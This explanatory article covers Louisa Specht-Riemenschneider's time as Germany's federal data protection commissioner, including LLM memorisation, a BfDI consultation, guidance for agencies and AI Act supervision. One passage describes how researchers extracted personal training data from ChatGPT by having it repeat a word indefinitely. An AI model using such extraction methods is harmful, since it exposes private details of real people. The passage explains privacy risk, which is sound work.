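# Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider as Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner: AI and enabling data protection

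## Who is Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, and what did she mean by data protection that enables?

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider is a German legal scholar who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from 3 September 2024 to the end of September 2026. The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority the commissioner heads. She came to the post from a law chair in Bonn with the view that a data protection authority should draw clear red lines and then show people how to carry out their projects lawfully within them. This approach is called "enabling data protection", and AI was one of the three fields in which she most wanted to try it.

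### The law and the office

The law in question is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It governs the processing of personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, as well as diagnoses and location traces that can be linked to someone. Processing covers almost anything one can do with such data, from collecting to deleting them, and it always needs a legal basis. The best-known basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which lets an organisation process data for good reasons of its own unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them.

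General principles also apply. An organisation must be open about what it does with data, keep to the purpose for which it collected them, and be able to account for both. AI fits these principles badly. In the interview that opens the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the authority's activity report for 2025, Specht-Riemenschneider said the principles date from fifty years ago and presuppose a fundamentally different kind of data processing from that used in AI.

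The BfDI is an independent federal authority with about 380 staff. It can issue warnings, ban a use of data and impose fines, as AFP (2026) reported in *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann im Amt*. It supervises federal ministries and agencies, including the federal police and intelligence services, and a few sectors outside the federal administration, notably telecommunications and some statutory health insurers. In 2025 it fined one telecommunications provider a total of €45 million. Courts can overrule the commissioner, and a case against the government's press office over the federal government's Facebook page did not end to her satisfaction.

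Each German state has its own data protection supervision, and the state authorities oversee most private companies. Bavaria, for example, is responsible for a start-up that trains a language model in Munich, and Specht-Riemenschneider could not open proceedings against it. She had direct authority over AI in cases such as a federal agency buying a chatbot or a health insurer under her supervision analysing its members' data. The federal government wants to move the supervision of business to the BfDI, and the states oppose this. When her successor first met the press in October 2026, he still had to remind journalists that supervising businesses was mostly the state authorities' job, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*.

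She could influence everyone else but not give them orders. The commissioner comments on draft laws, publishes guidance, works out common positions with the state authorities in a standing conference (the DSK), and represents Germany on the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR. These limits give the office a practical reason to favour advice over prohibition, at least for private-sector AI, whatever its head believes.

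### A professor of data economy law

Specht-Riemenschneider had believed this for some time. She studied law in Bremen and took her doctorate and her habilitation, the qualification for a German professorship, in Freiburg. She then held professorships in Cologne and Passau before taking the chair at Bonn. According to her official biography, the BfDI's *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider*, the chair's title covered civil law, data economy law, data protection, digitisation and artificial intelligence. Data economy law governs who may use, share and sell data, so privacy is only one part of it. In Bonn she also directed a centre for the usability of medical data. She oversaw the creation of the Data Institute, a project of the federal economics and interior ministries. In *Ein Dateninstitut für Deutschland*, published in the journal *MMR*, Specht-Riemenschneider (2022) had already argued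 for such a body, calling it a missing piece in the mosaic of the data economy.

Her work on consumer policy already treated access to data as a means of protection. By January 2021 she was deputy chair of the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV), an independent body that has advised the federal ministry responsible for consumer policy since 2014. That month the council published its report on the position of consumers, *Gutachten zur Lage der Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2021). More telling for her later career is the council's workshop report *Personalisierte Verbraucherinformation*, on consumer information tailored to the individual. She spoke at the council's event on the subject. Such information requires personal data, and here the data would serve the person they describe. In its *Sondernewsletter*, the council also argued that automated decisions and AI cannot be made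 transparent or kept under control unless researchers are free to study them, citing a newspaper article she had co-written in November 2021.

The clearest early statement of her view is an article of 27 June 2022 that she wrote with Moritz Hennemann, the law professor who later succeeded her. Its title called for *Datenrealpolitik*, roughly a realpolitik of data. They described building efficient and resilient global data ecosystems, including trade in data, as "a question of the future for the free world" (quoted in Dachwitz 2026, *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*). Later that year, Hennemann developed the idea in his own paper, *Datenrealpolitik* (2022). He wrote that data flows are normal in a modern society, which often wants them, and that they bring both welfare gains and new risks. His paper is only indirect evidence of what she thought, but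 in the joint article, written two years before she was chosen as commissioner, she herself treats the use of data as something to organise well.

The Bundestag elected her on 16 May 2024, after a long search. The Social Democrats had not wanted to back her predecessor, Ulrich Kelber, for another term, and the two other governing parties, the Greens and the liberal FDP, agreed on her instead. She belongs to no party. She took office on 3 September 2024. The law sets the term at five years, as heise online noted in *Data Protection*, which would have taken her to 2029. On 17 March 2026 (Hausding, *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten*, 2026), she announced her resignation for health reasons, but she stayed on until a successor was ready. The Bundestag elected Hennemann on 25 June 2026. Dachwitz puts the handover at the end of September, while AFP has Hennemann starting on 1 October.

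### Red lines and a corridor

On her first day she named health, AI and security as her priorities. In the BfDI's press release *New BfDI takes office* (2024) she promised data protection that "clearly shows red lines" and offers constructive solutions within them, "a corridor of the possible". She wanted to talk to lawmakers, researchers and industry earlier than the authority had before, learn where they saw difficulties, and have lawful solutions ready in time. For AI this meant real-world labs, in which developers try out a system while the authority watches and advises. The authority later built one, called ReguLab. She also said data protection authorities should supervise AI.

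At her first press conference she said she did "not want to be restricted to the role of the naysayer", as quoted in heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*. She asked the government to involve her office early when it drafted laws. Kelber had complained repeatedly that drafts reached the authority late and that ministries then ignored its comments. An authority that sees a bill a few days before the cabinet does can object to it but has little chance of helping to redesign it, so the rest of her programme largely depended on early involvement.

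She did not promise leniency. At the same press conference she called the GDPR a gold standard but said it still lacked enforcement, above all against large internet companies. She saw no reason to reconsider the court cases she had inherited. On security, she said that freedom must never be sacrificed for safety, and that the risk of false suspicion grows with every record the state collects. The government was planning wider use of facial recognition at the time. She said the law already permitted it in certain areas, but that it could not simply be allowed for every kind of criminal prosecution, and that conditions also applied to images freely available on the internet. Her answer included both the red line and the corridor, with some uses allowed, others not, and a duty on the legislator to say which.

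More generally, she thought lawmakers should state more clearly which kinds of data processing society wants. She thought it unfair that the whole responsibility fell on the people whose data were at stake and the organisations that processed them. Much of her idea of enabling data protection rests on this complaint. When the law is vague, a careful organisation may drop a lawful project, while a careless one goes ahead with an unlawful one. Clearer rules and earlier advice help careful organisations without benefiting careless ones.

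Health offers the best example of this method. The Health Research Data Centre, a federal facility through which researchers can apply to use health data, opened in October 2025. The BfDI advised on it throughout, and says its staff worked with the centre on how to pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes), on the secure environments in which researchers work with them, and on the application and approval procedure. This put the safeguards in place as the data became usable. Specht-Riemenschneider applied the same reasoning to data read directly from the brain, which can already let paralysed people control computers. She said data protection must not cut off that possibility but must still address the danger of misuse.

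She seems to have moved somewhat towards enforcement in her second year. In the 2026 interview she said that she asked herself more than before how effective the law was. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, were unlawfully processing billions of records, and the authorities could not get hold of them. By mid-2025 her own mobile number was among the data on sale. This is awkward for the enabling approach, which works on organisations that want to comply but does nothing to stop data brokers that don't.

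### Does protection bring people in?

The programme rests on an argument about trust. A digital service that runs on personal data is worth little if people don't use it. People sign up, and keep their data there, when they trust the service. That trust depends on effective protection, because a known security hole is enough to damage it. Protection therefore increases use, and the common view that privacy and progress conflict is mistaken.

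Her authority applied the argument to innovation in general, describing data protection as a mark of quality that strengthens trust in a new product. In a 2025 keynote speech in Berlin, which heise online covered in *BfDI*, she extended it to the whole economy, saying that data protection should become an advantage for Germany as a business location, in a digital order that relies neither on complete surveillance nor on commerce alone. Her predecessor, Kelber, had already told the Bundestag in June 2024 that data protection promotes innovation because it creates trust. The two commissioners shared this theory and differed more in temperament and willingness to compromise, notably on digital health, where Dachwitz judges her to have been clearly more flexible.

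The electronic patient record became the test case. Since 15 January 2025, Germany's statutory health insurers have created one for every member who does not object. A few weeks earlier, security researchers had demonstrated security flaws in the system at a hackers' congress, and the nationwide launch was delayed while engineers fixed them. Specht-Riemenschneider concluded that fixing flaws quickly restores trust. She also wanted her authority to regain its former veto over the system's security.

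She had a way of checking, too. In 2025 she started the Data Barometer, a series of representative surveys on data protection. Regulators, she said, should not rest their decisions on anecdotes about what people supposedly want. The survey on the patient record covered 1,666 people, according to the University of Würzburg's *How competent are you when it comes to data protection* (2026). The results published in December 2025 refer to the roughly 1,500 with statutory insurance, presumably a subset of these. Interviewers asked whether people knew the record, used it, had objected to it or planned to, what they understood about it, and with whom they would share their data. The main answers, from heise online's *Survey by Data Protection Officers*, were these:

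| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Know the record, at least by name | 95% |
| Actively use it | 12% |
| Plan to use it actively within six months | 42% |
| Have objected to it | 7% |
| Wrongly think it exists only after they register and install an app | 43% |
| Know that they can delete documents themselves | 36% |
| Want extensive settings for sharing their data | 83% |
| Would give pseudonymised data to research | 70% |

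Of those who had objected, 55 per cent named data protection and data security as the decisive reason. Specht-Riemenschneider took this as support for her view that interest in the record was high, that worry about security was the main reason for refusing it, and that anyone who wanted people to accept it therefore had to close the security gaps.

The figures support that less than they seem to. Of the 1,500 people surveyed, about 105 (7 per cent) refused the record, and about 58 of those (55 per cent) did so over data protection. With a group of 105, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Those 58 people also make up less than 4 per cent of the sample, while 88 per cent do not actively use the record, so distrust strong enough to make someone object explains very little of the low use. Some of the others may hold back out of a milder distrust, but ignorance looks like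 at least as good an explanation when 43 per cent have the basic mechanism wrong. In its activity report, the BfDI insists that the GDPR's security requirements are not to blame for the low take-up, which is a fair defence of the rules but not evidence that stricter ones would raise take-up.

People's reports of their own behaviour are also unreliable. Twelve per cent of those with statutory insurance would be roughly seven to nine million people, depending on whether children are counted. Yet heise online, citing the agency that runs the system, reports that around four million have the digital identity needed to use the record. Either many respondents defined active use loosely, or the sample leaned towards people interested in such things. The same caution applies to the 42 per cent who planned to start within six months, and to the two thirds of respondents in another of the surveys who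 could well imagine using a consent manager. This is a service that passes a person's privacy choices on to websites so that they need not click through every cookie banner. Few such services exist, and saying yes in an interview doesn't commit anyone to using one.

Psychologists call the wider problem the privacy paradox, in which people voice great concern about their data and then give them away. The Würzburg researchers, who developed a four-question test of data protection knowledge with the BfDI, trace it partly to gaps in knowledge and partly to designs that steer users towards disclosure. If worried people use a service anyway, protection may matter less for adoption than she supposed. And if people cannot judge how well a service protects them, a reassuring advertisement might win as much trust as a repaired security hole. Her argument about trust assumes that trust depends on real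 protection, which an opinion survey cannot test. Usage records from before and after a security fix would test this better, as would a trial that gave similar groups different privacy settings and counted how many people in each kept using the service.

The Data Barometer is even less able to measure effects on innovation, because the people it surveys don't decide whether to build something. Surveys of companies point in both directions. Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), published by the digital industry's association days before she left office, reports that data protection hinders the use of AI in half of companies and that nine in ten want a reform of the GDPR and its supervision. A survey of about 500 senior decision-makers for the Foundation for Data Protection found that many companies regard a high level of protection as a competitive advantage, according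 to heise online's *Data Protection 2026*. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, and both findings may be true of the same company. Bitkom's headline figure also doesn't separate rules that forbid a project from uncertainty about whether they do, and an authority's advice can resolve only the uncertainty.

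## What did her office tell those who build, use and supervise AI?

Much of the uncertainty about AI arises because large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, can reproduce parts of their training text, which contains information about real people. Lawyers disagree about whether the model itself therefore contains personal data. If it does, the GDPR covers every copy of the model, and anyone who stores or runs one needs a legal basis and must answer to the people whose data are in it. Otherwise, the GDPR covers only the training, what users type in and what they get out.

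### Why memorisation is a legal problem

*Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, by two of Specht-Riemenschneider's staff (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), traces the problem to how developers train an LLM. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet. For Llama 3-70B, Meta used 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the model is trained to predict the next token. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more probable.

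The finished model contains no copy of its training text. But if a passage occurs often or is very distinctive, the weights can make its continuation so probable that the model reproduces it. The BfDI calls this memorisation, whether the model reproduces the passage word for word or only in substance. For example, if a hundred web pages carry the same sentence with a woman's name and telephone number, and someone types the start of that sentence, the model may well complete it with her number, even though it has no stored entry for her.

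The Erlangen law professor Pesch writes in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that researchers have extracted training data, some of it personal, from all the important pretrained LLMs. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, until it stopped and printed training text, including a real person's contact details. If a prompt produces a certain text once in a thousand attempts on average, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63 per cent after a thousand. This matters legally because the GDPR's test for identifiability covers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and a thousand automated attempts cost little.

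The GDPR also gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data deleted. These rights are harder to apply to an LLM than to a database, because the information is spread over the model's weights rather than stored in a row that a clerk can find and change. Questioning the model doesn't reliably show what the weights contain, since LLMs also invent facts about people. Pesch points out that an LLM could even undo a deletion elsewhere by reproducing something a website has already taken down.

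Hamburg's state authority (HmbBfDI) took a different view in its discussion paper *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten* (2024), which held that LLMs store no personal data. Pesch, relying on two independent sources, reports that the authority abandoned this position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

### What thirty respondents thought

Specht-Riemenschneider put the problem to a public consultation from 10 July to 31 August 2025. At the launch, she said she wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" and needed the help of providers and researchers to do so (BfDI, 2025). The consultation had seven specific questions and an open one. Among other things, the BfDI asked when an LLM could count as anonymous, what respondents did to prevent memorisation, how they judged the risk of extraction, and how they handled requests for access, correction or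 deletion. It also held a round table.

Her staff analysed 30 submissions. Associations sent 36 per cent of them and companies 17 per cent, and business as a whole accounted for more than half. The rest came from academics, lawyers, public bodies, civil society and private individuals. Bortnikov and Gosten give these results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is an LLM anonymous? | Depends on the risk in the particular case: 67%; always: 17%; never: 17% |
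| How high is the risk that someone extracts personal data? | Real or high: 37%; low: 27%; reduced by safeguards: 16%; varies: 11%; the output is not personal data: 9% |
| How can people's rights be met? | Filters and other measures around the model: 76%; impossible to tell who is affected: 16%; removing data from the model: 4%; changing the law: 4% |

These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, not measurements of any model or rulings by the BfDI. Some respondents probably skipped questions, because not all the percentages fit thirty answers. The 76 per cent, for example, would fit 19 out of 25.

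Public bodies disagreed about whether LLMs are anonymous, so two authorities under the same law could treat the same chatbot in opposite ways. One said it never treats LLMs as anonymous, because the conditions for anonymity can hardly be met in practice. Another said an LLM is always anonymous because it is a mathematical abstraction. That view contradicts an opinion the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024.

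The majority's risk-based test has some support in the GDPR. Pesch notes that the regulation recognises only two categories, anonymous and personal, but that cost, time and available technology all count in deciding between them. An LLM could therefore be anonymous even if someone could extract data from it, as long as nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person that way. She doubts that public chatbots would qualify, because a prompt as simple as "Who is …" can bring out training data. The digital policy association D64 warned in its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that strict anonymisation could make LLMs lose their ability to represent and connect knowledge about the real world. Bitkom (2025) wanted the BfDI to consider small, adapted models as well as the largest ones, since many companies use them and they raise the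 same questions about memorisation and individual rights.

The preference for filters is mostly about feasibility. Deleting someone's data properly would mean removing it from the training set and retraining the model, which respondents considered too expensive. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which removes information from a finished model, but most respondents didn't think it reliable yet. Pesch, however, says unlearning is usually laborious rather than impossible, but that removing some data can make the remaining data easier to extract. A filter blocks the output but leaves the weights unchanged. That may be adequate for a chatbot that runs only on its provider's servers, but it is much weaker protection when anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

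### A guide for federal bodies

On 22 December 2025 the BfDI published *KI in Behörden*, a 46-page guide to using AI lawfully in federal agencies. It deals with systems built on LLMs, such as chatbots, and covers personal data, responsibility, legal bases, individual rights and data that is especially sensitive.

Training a model and using it are different kinds of processing, and an agency needs a legal basis for each. Companies often rely on legitimate interest. The GDPR doesn't allow public authorities to do so when they perform their tasks, so an agency generally needs a statute that covers its project. How specific the statute must be depends on how deeply the project intrudes on people's rights. Bortnikov and Gosten explain that the depth of the intrusion depends on the amount and kind of data and on the consequences for the people concerned. The BfDI concedes that existing legal bases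 often don't fit the way AI works, and the commissioner asked lawmakers for better ones.

The guide lists several problems with LLMs, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*. Nobody can fully follow how an LLM arrives at its output, and false output conflicts with the principle that personal data must be accurate. A model can disclose memorised data by accident or through an attack, and bias in the training data can make the results unfair. The law firm Loschelder's *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026) adds two practical problems from the guide. Several companies may be involved in providing a model, which makes it hard to say who is responsible, and many models run outside the EU or can be accessed from there.

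Most of the remedies reduce the personal data that goes into a model or comes out of it. The BfDI advises agencies to remove names, telephone numbers and tax numbers from training data as far as possible, or to replace them with codes. It recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record changes the model much. It also recommends smaller models where they suffice, because they memorise less. Other recommended measures include output filters, limits on who may use the system and regular simulated attacks. The BfDI points to recognised methods for correcting bias, and it asks agencies to consider whether a provider uses European data centres.

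Her office wrote all this for federal bodies. Loschelder told its corporate clients that they could use the guide for orientation. That is sensible for the technical advice, but the reasoning on legal bases applies less well to companies, because they may invoke legitimate interest and mostly answer to the state authorities.

In a hypothetical example, a federal agency has 200,000 letters from citizens about a benefit. It wants to fine-tune an LLM (train a finished model further) on them so that staff can draft replies faster.

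The letters mention addresses, illnesses and debts, and some describe relatives who never wrote to the agency. People wrote to get an answer, and training a model is a different purpose, so the agency needs a statute that permits it. Health data need an additional justification. A general clause that lets agencies process whatever data their tasks require might be enough for harmless form letters, but it looks like a weak basis for thousands of medical histories.

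So the agency should first ask whether it needs the real letters. Invented letters and good sample replies might teach the style just as well. If it needs the real ones, it can strip out names and numbers, delete duplicates and choose a small model. A letter without a name may still identify its writer if it describes a rare disease in a small village, so staff should also try to extract such details from the finished model. Pesch would focus the risk assessment on the agency's own files. In her view, the data the original developer took from the internet matter less, unless fine-tuning makes them easier to extract.

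Once the tool is open to staff, a clerk in another department might bring out details from a letter that she has no right to read. Everyone who uses the fine-tuned model uses the same weights, so the agency can't restrict access letter by letter as it could in a filing system. The agency would probably do better to leave the letters out of the training, keep them in a database, and have the software fetch for each query only those that the clerk may open. This is retrieval-augmented generation, which respondents to the consultation listed among the system-level measures. If a citizen then successfully demands deletion, the agency deletes the letter from the database and the tool can no longer draw on it. With the fine-tuned model, the agency would have to block the output and wait for the next round of training.

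The legal basis may fail again if the tool does more than draft. In its guidance on AI in public administration, Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2026) considers a general clause usually insufficient once AI helps shape an official decision, for instance by hiding unusual cases or anticipating the legal assessment. The guidance concerns state law, but a federal agency whose staff merely signed the model's rejection letters would have a similar problem.

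### If someone else trained the model unlawfully

An agency will normally start from a model that a company has trained, and the company may have broken the law in training it. Specht-Riemenschneider addressed this at her first press conference in September 2024. heise online reported that the federal and state authorities were discussing a "risk of infection", meaning that unlawful training might taint any later use of the model. She said the issue also affected research data, for example, not only face-search services such as Clearview and PimEyes, and needed a general answer, which did not yet exist.

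The European Data Protection Board answered part of this question three months later, in Opinion 28/2024. If the finished model contains no personal data, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. If it does, the authorities must judge case by case, and an organisation that adopts another's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The answer therefore depends largely on whether an LLM is anonymous, and the consultation's respondents disagreed about that. It is also difficult for an agency to check whether training was lawful, because developers disclose little about their training data. The question is narrower than in 2024 but remains open for most well-known LLMs.

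### ReguLab

ReguLab, the BfDI's real-world lab or regulatory sandbox, began work in early 2026. Federal bodies, research institutions and companies can apply if they have a concrete use case and face a fundamental data protection question. The BfDI favours projects whose results will help others. Selected participants agree on a plan with the authority, including goals and a timetable. BfDI staff then follow the technical development and assess it legally for several months. According to heise online's *Legal uncertainty costs ideas*, the participants receive a confidential report at the end, and the BfDI publishes a separate one.

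ReguLab's first call concerned a provision that lets health and long-term care insurers search their data for health risks to individual members. The questions were whether insurers may train AI on health data and when they need extra safeguards. The BfDI wrote in its activity report that it had found participants in the health field, but did not name them. In March 2026 it told the Bundestag that ReguLab was already putting the sandbox approach into practice successfully. That claim was early, because the first call had only recently gone out and no public ReguLab report seems to have appeared before Specht-Riemenschneider left. Her model was the British data protection authority's sandbox, which had been running for five years.

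ReguLab cannot exempt anyone from the GDPR. In a May statement on a bill to give authorities more room for experiments, the BfDI (2026) made the related point that the GDPR ranks above such national clauses.

Her office, the BfDI, also took part in a separate simulation of the sandbox required by the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets product-safety and related duties for AI. The Federal Network Agency, the BfDI and Hesse's digital ministry published a joint final report on the project (Bundesnetzagentur, BfDI and HMD, 2026). Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) describes the planned sandbox as a place for companies to test AI systems under supervision before selling them.

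### Who should supervise the AI Act?

The Federal Network Agency was to run that sandbox because the government had chosen it as the main supervisor under the AI Act. On taking office, Specht-Riemenschneider had argued that the data protection authorities should have that role, citing their expertise, the independence the AI Act requires and the comparatively low cost. Volker Wissing, then digital minister, had already backed the Federal Network Agency. The end of the governing coalition and new elections then delayed the bill, according to heise online's *AI Act*.

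In the reasoning attached to its bill, the government argued that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience in regulating products. She objected in BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), a written statement for a parliamentary hearing on 23 March 2026. She called the argument a problematic generalisation and said that protecting fundamental rights is part of regulating AI. She added that the AI Act takes the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for high-risk AI in especially sensitive areas. These include law enforcement, border control, elections and the administration of justice, and the bill also put the Federal Network Agency in charge of them at federal level.

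Her argument is strongest for those areas, where the state itself uses the AI and the supervisor must be independent of it. The government had a fair point about ordinary commercial products, since the AI Act's testing and documentation duties resemble product-safety law more than data protection law.

By then she had stopped asking for the main role. The bill required the market surveillance authorities, which check products under the AI Act, to involve the data protection authorities where their remit was affected. She thought this too vague and proposed a two-part procedure. The data protection authorities would write and update binding guidelines, which the market surveillance authorities would apply in simple cases. In complex cases that the guidelines didn't fit, the market surveillance authorities would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account.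 Lessons from those cases would go into the guidelines.

She based this on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice of 4 July 2023 concerning Meta and the German competition authority. The court held that an authority which has to examine data protection questions in its own work must cooperate with the data protection authorities. Such questions also arise under the AI Act, a product-safety law, which lets providers of certain AI systems process especially sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The maker of recruitment software, for example, might use applicants' ethnic origin to check whether the software discriminates. She wanted the German act to state that the data protection authorities decide whether the maker has kept within the limits. Her procedure could have spared companies contradictory decisions, but it would also have required the federal and state authorities to agree on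 the guidelines, and she did not explain how they would do so quickly.

The act is dated 22 July 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and came into force a week later. It makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the place for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, specialised authorities supervise some sectors, and the agency is responsible wherever the act names no other authority. The data protection authorities keep their powers under the GDPR, and the BfDI can also request technical tests of certain high-risk systems under the AI Act. The maker of the recruitment software may therefore still have to answer to two authorities.

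## How did she want to change data protection law?

In September 2024 Specht-Riemenschneider called the GDPR a gold standard that lacked enforcement. She sounded harsher in *Eine deutsche Datengesetzgebung der Zukunft* (Specht-Riemenschneider, 2025), the slides for a conference of intellectual property lawyers in Berlin on 16 October 2025. She wrote that data protection law in its present form does not achieve its goal of informational self-determination, the right of people to decide who may know and use which information about them.

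The two statements are consistent if the gold standard is the rights in the GDPR and the failure is in how people are supposed to exercise them. She had hinted at this in 2024, when she said that private individuals could enforce their claims against large internet companies only at great expense, as heise online reported. By April 2025 she was open to a partial reform of the GDPR, provided everyone agreed at the outset to leave its core alone, according to heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight*. By October she was blaming the law's design as well as its enforcement. Even perfect enforcement of the consent rules would leave people clicking through banners they don't read.

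### Two laws and six market failures

She argues that data economy law, such as the EU's Data Act, also misses its goal, because data have not become usable enough for competition and innovation. She blames market failures, in which people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off overall than they could have been. In her view, data protection law and data economy law both do too little to counter these failures. She disagrees with the many companies that blame data protection, and one of her slides is headed "DSGVO verhindert nicht!" (the GDPR does not prevent it).

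She lists six of them without examples. The examples below are illustrations:

| Market failure | How it weakens self-determination | How it keeps data out of use |
|---|---|---|
| Information gaps | An app user can't see which companies receive her location | A buyer can't judge a data set before seeing it |
| High transaction costs | Reading every privacy policy takes longer than any single choice is worth | A hospital has to negotiate a separate contract with each research partner |
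| Limited rationality | People click "accept all" because the article is waiting behind the banner | A manager fears a fine more than a missed discovery |
| Weak competition | Someone who dislikes a dominant platform's terms has no real alternative | A machine manufacturer keeps operating data from independent repair firms |
| Network effects | A user stays because her friends are there | A newcomer has few users and therefore little data |
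| Effects on others (externalities) | Uploading an address book reveals other people's numbers | A patient who shares her data helps future patients but gains little herself |

From this she concludes that data protection and data use are compatible up to a point. One slide shows a production curve by the economist Wolfgang Kerber, which presumably marks the greatest attainable combinations of the two. Below the curve, better rules can increase both. For example, a standard procedure for giving researchers hospital data could prevent leaks and save months of negotiation. On the curve, increasing one reduces the other.

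The weakest step is her assumption that Europe is well below the curve. She doesn't measure how far below, and the Data Act had applied only since 12 September 2025, about a month before the conference, so it was too early to say it had failed. Market failure is also an odd standard for a fundamental right. Even in a perfect market, with full information and plenty of competitors, some people would sell their medical histories because they needed the money, and many lawyers would still want to forbid it.

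The list of failures also doesn't point to one remedy. Clearer notices might address information gaps, and breaking up platforms might address weak competition. She chose to have lawmakers decide more themselves, which works only if they resist lobbying better than individuals resist prompts to consent, such as cookie banners.

### Permit, forbid or really ask

Lawmakers must not duck the issue, she wrote. Her remedy has three parts:

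- For purposes that society wants to favour, the law itself would permit the processing, and people would have a right to object. She calls such processing "privileged". Legal bases for AI training in every sector were, she wrote, overdue.
- The law would ban uses that society does not want. No consent or balancing of interests could then rescue them.
- Where consent remains, the law would set clear conditions for a genuine choice, with more detailed rules on consent and on standard terms.

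She also wanted effective enforcement on platforms and effective penalties.

The case for a special rule on AI training is that the existing legal bases fit it badly. She told a news agency that many models learn from data about third parties, whose consent is often impossible to obtain, according to osna.fm's *German Data Protection Authority Warns Over AI Training Using Third-Party Data*. A company can rely on legitimate interest instead, but the balancing of interests doesn't always favour the company. She wanted Europe to debate which uses of AI to permit or prohibit, and said that AI that improves therapies should be assessed differently from AI that monitors employees. In her 2025 keynote, she had already asked for "tangible criteria" for AI training if the EU reopened the GDPR, and mentioned proposals for a separate AI data protection regulation, according to heise online.

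In her slides, she points to the European Health Data Space as an existing model. This EU regulation lists the purposes for which others may reuse health data, including training algorithms. It forbids some uses, such as advertising, and lets patients opt out. Extending this model to every sector would be difficult because a public body examines each application before anyone gets the health data, but nobody examines a company's plan to collect text from the open web.

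Most of this would need EU legislation, because a German statute cannot change the GDPR. Germany has more freedom to legislate on research. In *Interview Prof. Specht Riemenschneider* (October 2024), she said that the data protection authorities had long been calling for a research data act with uniform federal rules.

A week after her slides, the German Federal Government proposed adding a sentence to the GDPR's recitals stating that all legal bases are equivalent (*German proposal for simplification of the GDPR*, 2025). It complained that some authorities and courts were giving priority to consent. This is close to her view that consent can't be relied on for everything. But none of the government's short-term proposals bans anything, and most lighten the duties of organisations. For example, they would let organisations put privacy information behind a link or QR code, make it easier to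 refuse excessive requests for access, and replace the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches with three working days.

### One post under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman writes in a public post that her brother Jonas is back in hospital with depression. A company wants to train a chatbot on this post and millions of other public ones.

Under the current GDPR, the company could ask her for consent, but it has no practical way of asking Jonas. So it will rely on legitimate interest, which requires it to show that it needs the data and that the balance of interests favours it. In summary proceedings in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this reasoning for Meta's training on public posts. Other courts may reach a different conclusion about another company. The woman may object, but she has to give reasons arising from her particular situation, and the company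 can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The remark about Jonas is harder to justify, because health data need an additional exception. One exception covers data that people have obviously made public themselves, but Jonas did not make this information public.

If the balancing fails, the training was unlawful. Like the European Data Protection Board, Specht-Riemenschneider did not think this had to taint the model forever. She rejected an "absolute infection thesis" but said the system would have to be sealed off until the developer had made the model anonymous.

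Under her own proposal, a statute would set out whether and on what conditions the company may train on such posts. The company would not need to pass a balancing test for each project, and the woman could object. A ban might still stop an employer from using the same posts to train a tool that looks for signs of depression in staff. The slides do not settle whether a commercial chatbot deserves a privilege, whether people must give reasons for an objection, or what happens to health data. A right to object helps Jonas little if he doesn't know about the post, and an objection comes too late once the model has memorised the post. The statute would therefore have to require notice and a waiting period before training starts.

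The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, lies between the two. It would amend the GDPR to state that a company may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The company would still have to balance interests and take safeguards, and the woman could object without giving reasons. The Commission also proposed a new exception for sensitive data that end up in the training set despite precautions. If the company found the remark about Jonas, it would have to remove it, or keep it out of the model's output if removal took disproportionate effort.

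The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. If a supplier sold the posts with codes in place of account names, the company might argue that the GDPR, including the right to object, did not apply to it. The argument would probably fail for public posts, since anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find its author. It would be more likely to succeed for coded purchase histories.

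### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

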